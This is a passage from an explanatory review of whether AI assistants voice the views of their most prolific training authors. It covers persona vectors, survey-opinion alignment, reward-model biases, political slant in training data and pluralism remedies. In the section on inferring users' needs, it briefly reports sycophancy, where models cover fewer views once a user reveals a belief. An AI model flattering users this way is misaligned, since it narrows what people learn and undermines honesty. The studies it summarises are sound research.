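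| Qwen | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | Poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
| Llama | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | Procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

In two of the three models, the zealot and the narcissist are among the five roles least like the default assistant. This counts against the cruder form of the worry, that models take after loud, self-assured people who write too much. The roles most like the default mostly involve explaining, summarising or checking things, which suggests that it takes after professional and reference writers.

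But the map shows only which roles the assistant resembles, not where its manner came from. An assistant told to act as a generalist hardly has to change anything, so the two points would be close together whatever the source of that manner. The researchers also drew up the list of roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, itself an assistant, so the list may leave out kinds of author that matter here. It did include a blogger, a podcaster and an influencer, but none of them was among the five nearest or five farthest roles in any model.

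Lu and colleagues checked whether the scales existed before post-training by running the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base version. The main scales were nearly identical in the two models. So the base model already distinguished a consultant's text from a ghost's in much the same way, although this doesn't show which of the two it would write by itself.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such distinctions appear. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they had a snapshot continue some stories about a character with the trait and others about a character with its opposite. The difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets of stories gave a "persona vector",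 which they added back to the model's activity to test whether it strengthened the trait.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early snapshots still worked on the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final versions began at only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers repeated the analysis on another open model, Apertus-8B, and got similar results.

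The evil vector had reached its full strength by about 12 billion tokens of training, when an author who wrote one token in every 100 million would have contributed about 120 tokens. So models probably learn broad traits like this from what many writers have in common, before they could learn much about most individual writers. Post-training then made some of these traits harder to bring out. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, and DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors.

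### Survey answers before and after post-training

A model's opinions are a separate matter from its tone. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions match perfectly. The models are old, but the study is still a useful comparison of base and post-trained versions. The table gives some of its scores.

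| | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on low incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The most heavily trained of them, text-davinci-003, was further from every group in the table than either base model was, because it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99 percent, higher than any group of actual Democrats would give him.

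The base models' results fit neither kind of prolific writer very well. Pew's prolific political tweeters mostly placed themselves near the ends of the ideological scale, and journalists and academics aren't usually poor. But the differences between groups are small, and the results may have a statistical explanation. A model that spread its probability evenly over the options would be closest to whichever group had the most evenly spread answers, regardless of who wrote its training text.

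The post-trained models' results support the view that raters shape the default assistant's voice. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated answers for an earlier model, InstructGPT, were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues note that these raters resemble the groups whose opinions the post-trained models matched. They also warn that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models were not publicly known, so the resemblance isn't proof. Hardly any of the InstructGPT raters were 65 or older, and all nine models matched that age group poorly, but these included the base models, which no rater had influenced. The post-trained model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so post-training doesn't always bring a model closer to the opinions of liberal graduates.

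### Whose opinions reward models reward

If raters shape the default, their opinions should show up in reward models trained on their ratings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with 493 of the same survey questions. Seven open reward models scored the possible answers to each question, and Elle converted these scores into a distribution of opinion and compared it with the answers of the 60 groups.

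The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well, while those with more extreme political views ranked poorly. This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's post-trained models, and closer to what they found for base models. The group rankings were broadly similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

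One reason may be that developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on people's comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined what carries over from the original model. They used ten leading reward models, some made from Meta's Llama and some from Google's Gemma, to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

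In an earlier study, a reward model made from Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and one made from Gemma to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The pattern held across the ten models and 54 wordings. Reward models made from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those made from Gemma to words about relationships. The base versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way.

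Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same data. The gap shrank during training, but with 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. For a third starting model, Qwen, the gap remained even with that many.

This experiment changes only the pretraining. It means the corpus can influence the finished assistant twice, through the starting probabilities and again through the reward, so raters are a less independent source than the table suggests. It doesn't show that prolific authors benefit, because nobody has established why Llama ranks freedom above love. Meta and Google may simply have chosen different pretraining text.

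### Political content in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, randomly sampled documents from the data behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had other language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining data, 4.5 in OLMo 3's preference data and 6.3 in its fine-tuning data, although the preference and fine-tuning sets contained proportionally less political material.

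The researchers also asked the models about 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They sorted the statements into eight policy areas and compared each model's stance with the balance of documents for and against. The correlation averaged 0.88. OLMo 3's base version already leaned the same way as its later versions, so raters and guidelines can't fully explain an assistant's politics.

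Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight points, and the pretraining datasets correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore also correlate well with another model's data, which it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect.

They also counted documents, not authors, so their figures would be the same whether ten thousand left-leaning articles came from ten people or from ten thousand. To check their classifier, they looked up the known leanings of the news outlets in three of the datasets and found an imbalance in the same direction. This is some evidence that professional writers are a source of the imbalance, but it doesn't show whether the most productive journalists lean further left than the others.

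None of these studies traces a default persona to prolific authors. To do that, researchers would have to identify who wrote each text in an open corpus, limit how much text each author could contribute, train a new model on the result, and give it the same post-training as the original. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for trivia when they removed the relevant documents and retrained. If the new model had the same default persona, the worry would be much weaker as a claim about defaults.

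### When a model learns from another model's answers

The best evidence about post-training comes from a study that varied the fine-tuning data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks and answers. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

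On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of one Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly raised the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, since 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat has this effect because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers and refusals.

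Next they trained the models on two popular preference datasets. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where two of the three training methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points. The small changes occurred mainly because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in things like length and tone. When the reward favors neither side, training preserves the model's earlier odds of taking each one. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points.

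Raters can change a model's values, but only if the answers they see differ in values. With the usual datasets, the earlier AI system had more influence, even though its text was a small share of the training data. OLMo 3's fine-tuning set takes up 3 gigabytes, against about 4 terabytes for its main pretraining data. The influence came from the stage at which the model was trained on the text and how closely the text resembled the model's later task.

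The main limitation is that these were small models, trained without the many other steps that companies use. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later post by Engels and others, which reports that fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's raters and policies presumably produced much of GPT-3.5's neutrality, so choices that the company made for an old chatbot could still affect models that other people train years later.

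### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

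OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as a default, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example in which a user asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The user has said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat. The approved answer gives supporters' and critics' arguments, while the disapproved one says that the conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

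In a base model, the user's remark would shift the mixture's weights towards authors whom Democrats read. Under the guideline, the model should not let the remark change the slant of its coverage unless the user asks for that. If OpenAI's training follows the guideline, users will find it harder to get a perspective by hinting at it, but they can still get it just as easily by asking.

The guidelines could also explain why assistants resemble reference writers, since an encyclopedia would also summarize what supporters and critics say. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare OpenAI's models before and after the guidelines change, to test whether the default persona changes with them. As thezvi complains, the new version drops sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. The persona may change slowly, because OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully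 reflect the new version.

Written descriptions of an assistant can affect how it behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although none of the training examples had demonstrated this behavior. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is partly an attempt to use this effect by describing a kind of AI character that rarely appears in fiction. A company that does this is acting as an author who has a great deal of influence despite writing very few words.

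### AI systems as prolific authors

Marks and colleagues also think that text by and about earlier chatbots influences the characters that current assistants play, and that each generation may build on the last. They cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues included more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems in the pretraining data, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse.

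Developers rarely publish how much of their training text AI systems wrote, but even a small share could matter. Suppose that answers from one company's chatbots make up 150 billion tokens, or 1 percent, of a corpus of 15 trillion. If the chatbots write in a single recognisable manner, they amount to one author with a million times as much text as the author with 150,000 tokens.

Chatbots are also over-represented in text that follows a question to an AI assistant. Suppose the format of such a question is a thousand times more common before chatbots' text than before other authors' text. A prompt in that format then raises the odds that a chatbot is writing from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. This is almost the same result as in the reward example, but it occurs in a base model, before anyone has rated an answer.

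The worry that language models speak for their most prolific authors applies better to AI assistants than to heavy tweeters, because chatbots have written most of the existing text in the voice of an AI assistant. A company can try to remove this text from the corpus or train its model out of that style. If it does neither, its new assistant may sound like earlier ones mainly because they wrote so much in that role.

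## Whether being reachable by prompt counts as being represented

An assistant that sounds like other assistants by default may still write as a Quaker or a Marxist when asked. According to the persona-mixture reply, this answers the worry that models speak for their most prolific authors. But people who disagree with one another might want several things from a model, and having it write from their perspective on request is only one of them.

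### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, or represent a range of human values. Suppose 60 percent of the residents of the bypass town want the road, 30 percent want no road and 10 percent want a tunnel.

| | What the model has to do | In the bypass town |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Give all the reasonable answers | One reply sets out the case for the road, for no road and for a tunnel |
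| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully take up a perspective on request | When a user asks for an opponent's letter, the model writes one that an opponent would sign |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen population does | Of 100 replies, about 60 favour the road, 30 no road and 10 a tunnel |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

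A persona mixture does badly at presenting a range of views in one reply, because each reply draws on only one author. The exception is an author such as an encyclopedia editor, who summarises other people's views. If a view has 5 percent of the weight, a user would need 59 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A mixture does no better at distributional pluralism, unless the population to be matched is the text itself.

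The remaining kind is steerable pluralism, and even this requires more than the reply claims. Sorensen and colleagues require the response to reflect the perspective faithfully. A prompt can produce an outsider's idea of blindness, but that doesn't meet the requirement. The model must also have learned the perspective, and post-training must not have destroyed the ability to steer the model toward it.

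The worry is about both which values a model absorbs and what people will read. A defender can fairly object that a model able to argue for every side hasn't absorbed only one side's values. But people will still read only the answers to the prompts they type.

### How often people ask for another voice

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often users ask a model to change its perspective. The nearest figure comes from UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of a study of ChatGPT use. Only 0.4 percent of messages involved games or role-play, though that is still about ten million a day. The figure is a poor proxy because it leaves out requests such as the best conservative argument against a policy, which aren't role-play, and counts people playing games with a chatbot, most of whom aren't looking for another political outlook.

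There is better evidence that people seldom change how they use chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The complexity of a user's messages rose by 6 to 10 percent and the share of completed tasks by at most 2 percent. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and the heavy users had behaved differently from early on. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that how people word their requests settles within the first three to five conversations.

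None of this measures perspectives directly, and the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But if asking for other viewpoints is a habit like the rest, people who don't do it at the start probably won't pick it up through practice.

The best answer to this objection is that users may not have to ask. The mixture equation treats everything they type as evidence, so a model can infer what they need. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a system that summarises a user's persona from earlier conversations and adds the summary to the model's standing instructions. A vegan then gets vegan recipes without mentioning their diet again.

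This works well for recipes, but on contested questions it can narrow what the user reads. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks a crowd's answers into claims and checks how many of them a model covers. Models covered fewer when the user had revealed a belief. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but conditioning on that belief would have a similar effect even without flattery. Better inference about users could therefore give more people answers they find congenial, while each of them sees fewer views.

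### Who has to do the prompting

Someone who shares the default outlook gets it without typing anything extra. Everyone else has to notice that the default is an outlook, know of an alternative and describe it. Describing it takes little effort if a page of text can pick out even a very rare author. The first two steps are harder, probably most of all for occasional users, whom practice seems to help so little.

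Tools can reduce the burden. In 2023, Tech Monitor reported that OpenAI was extending "custom instructions" to ChatGPT's free users, who could then set rules once for all their conversations. That helps people who know which instructions to write. Other tools don't rely on the user. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that predicts answers from a range of demographic perspectives and combines them when the model is in use, though somebody still has to decide which demographic groups to include. In a case study of a survey question from Pakistan on which no answer had a clear majority, the combined predictions came close to the real responses.

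Prompting helps least when a system acts on its own. An agent that sorts a council's mail overnight may make a thousand small judgments about which complaints sound reasonable, with no user to suggest another point of view. It will make them all from its default point of view unless the developer or the council has specified something else.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats such specifications as a form of steerable pluralism, in which each organisation has the model follow its own policy. It also reports that, in one domain, models made similarly accurate final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. So a council that checked only the sorted mail might not notice that the agent was applying somebody else's values.

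### The case for a uniform default

Developers have good reasons to want the same behaviour every time. A customer-support bot shouldn't vary its refund policy in proportion to public opinion on refunds, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism may be undesirable in such settings. A model that matched a population would also express that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Someone who asked it a question only once would get one randomly drawn opinion and wouldn't learn that other people disagree.

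These are strong arguments against randomness, and the first two also count against unlimited steerability. They don't justify a one-sided default, because an assistant can give everyone the same answer and still include several views. The main danger of including several views is false balance, which gives a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could indicate how much support each view has, though they note that models at the time had difficulty expressing certainty accurately.

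### How many views assistants cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants already represent different viewpoints. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight assistants represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

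A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over questions. The eight assistants scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it raised the score only to 0.69, so a user who put each question to all eight would still have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints.

The researchers also computed a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. An assistant that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only one of the eight assistants, DeepSeek V3, did better. The assistants often failed to satisfy the majority too, so they weren't simply speaking for it. This may be partly because people in a large group disagree about whether an answer represents them.

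An earlier study of political slant had also tested seven of the models. Those that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With seven models and 15 questions this is only suggestive, but it makes sense, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views.

The required average of 4 is high enough that an answer giving six viewpoints one sentence each might earn a 3 from everybody and score zero. The models' rankings depended on the questions, with o4-mini doing best on the political ones and, in the weighted version, worst on the rest. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the participants were all English-speaking Americans.

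Developers can also train a model directly to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with one small model. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a set of models for different communities and another model to merge their outputs.

### Stance-distribution matching

Other remedies aim at the distribution of views across many answers. Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments showed how one-sided training destroys steerability, add a second penalty to the objective of reward training:

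$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and q is a target that the developer chooses. A smaller η makes the new penalty stronger. If each answer expresses a single perspective, the best possible shares are

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{reward}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

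where p_reward(s) is the share that perspective s would get from ordinary reward training. The result is a compromise between those shares and the target. Among answers that express the same perspective, the proportions stay as ordinary reward training would leave them, so the model still learns to prefer the better-rewarded ones.

In the earlier case, a perspective starts at 55 percent, earns 0.1 more reward than its rival and ends up with 99.5 percent of the answers at β = 50. An even target would reduce its share to 93 percent at η = 50, 62 percent at η = 5 and 53 percent at η = 1. If β then rises without limit while η stays at 5, the share stays at about 62 percent, whereas under ordinary training the rival would disappear.

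The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a value dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, and a target spread over a seven-point scale between its two ends.
2. A judge model picks out the training questions on which people at the two ends would answer differently.
3. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and a judge model places every answer on the scale.
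4. The software keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings. An answer gains reward if its position is rarer in the tally than in the target, and loses reward if it is more common.
5. The software adds this to the ordinary reward and updates the model.

In each of two runs on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side's share rose from 82 to 91 percent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second target was harder to approach because many questions involved both dimensions, so the reward worked against the target.

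The tally pools all the relevant questions, so a model could meet an even target by always taking the individualist side on half of them and the collectivist side on the other half. Everyone who asked the same question would still get the same side. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling as arguably more natural than making a model vary its stance whenever someone repeats a request. That is reasonable if the aim is balanced output overall, but it does little for a user with one question. They also haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability.

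### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead train a base model to get better at conditioning. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, and many of the tasks involve questions on which people differ. A training example usually starts with a description of the task, then gives a series of inputs and outputs in random order, such as survey questions and one person's answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has little information besides the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For each later output, it does best by using the earlier answers as evidence about who is answering. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to rely on the answers alone.

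The researchers trained models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on data from new sources. The table gives averages over the three. The first row shows the distance between the models' answers and the real distributions, most of which are of human responses. The other two rows show how many different valid answers a model gave in 100 attempts at tasks with many right answers.

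| | Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real distributions (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| Different valid answers, from a description | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Different valid answers, from a description and three examples | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Spectrum Tuning reduced the distance in 10 of 21 comparisons with the base models, made no clear difference in 10 and increased it in one. It therefore matched people only modestly better than the base models did. Most of the improvement in variety came when the prompt contained no examples, which is how most people write prompts.

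Three versions of Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, after seeing some of each person's earlier answers. They chose the right option about equally often, between 40 and 43 percent of the time. But the ordinary assistant typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of under 2 percent, compared with 22 percent for the base model and 26 percent with Spectrum Tuning, as calculated from their losses. The assistant was confident even when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this matters for agents, which should ask for direction when they are unsure what a user wants.

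Spectrum-tuned models do worse than ordinary assistants on general tests, and they often ignore instructions such as "answer in five words". The researchers acknowledge that good chat performance and a faithful spread of answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

### A base model that writes and an assistant that selects

Kang and colleagues combine two models without training either. In their "tandem", a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant picks one but cannot edit it. The tandem's replies were nearly as varied as the base models' own. On the booking dialogues, the researchers also compared how people and models order their moves over three turns, such as a request followed by an answer. The tandem's distance from the human pattern was 0.28, compared with about 0.33 for the larger base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for the larger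 assistants.

These tests covered English conversation and didn't measure opinions, where the selection step could undo the benefit. Suppose a fifth of the base model's replies express a certain view, and the assistant chooses among eight. If it always prefers that view, the view appears in 83 percent of the final replies, which is the chance that at least one of the eight expresses it. If it always prefers something else, the view appears only when all eight express it, about once in 390,000 replies. A tandem preserves the mixture only if the assistant judges fluency and relevance without favouring a side. Even then, the mixture is the base model's, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge carries the biases of the corpus.

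### Choosing the target

Every remedy that adjusts how often views appear needs a target. In stance-distribution matching, the developer specifies it. In Spectrum Tuning, it comes from the surveys in the training data and the population that the prompt describes. A tandem uses the base model's weights unchanged, which amounts to choosing the text as the target. In the invented example, a model matched to the text would say yes 78 percent of the time and one matched to the authors 36 percent, and no training method can settle which is right.

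Counting people seems fairer than counting words, but someone has to decide which people to count. Sorensen and colleagues asked in their 2024 roadmap which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match. Its users, the citizens of the country where it operates, and humanity as a whole would answer questions about religion differently. Counting people would also reproduce popular mistakes on questions of fact.

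Matching a population's overall opinions can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one favouring an option by 80 to 20 and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50-50 split. Checking the groups separately would catch this, but smaller groups have fewer survey answers to check against.

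A third rule gives every viewpoint the same weight, however many people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, one held by 61 percent of participants and the other by 5 percent, would score 0.66 if people count equally and 0.33 if viewpoints do. This third rule protects small minorities, but it makes the score depend on how finely the researchers divide opinion, because splitting one viewpoint into two would double its weight.

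A developer could also choose answers with a simulated jury. Sorensen and colleagues describe one in which each member scores an answer and a formula combines the scores. At one extreme the formula averages the scores, and at the other it counts only the lowest. Suppose nine jurors give one answer 10 and the tenth gives it 1, while all ten give a second answer 6. The first answer wins on the average, 9.1 to 6, but the second wins if only the lowest score counts, 6 to 1. The developer still has to choose the jurors and the setting.
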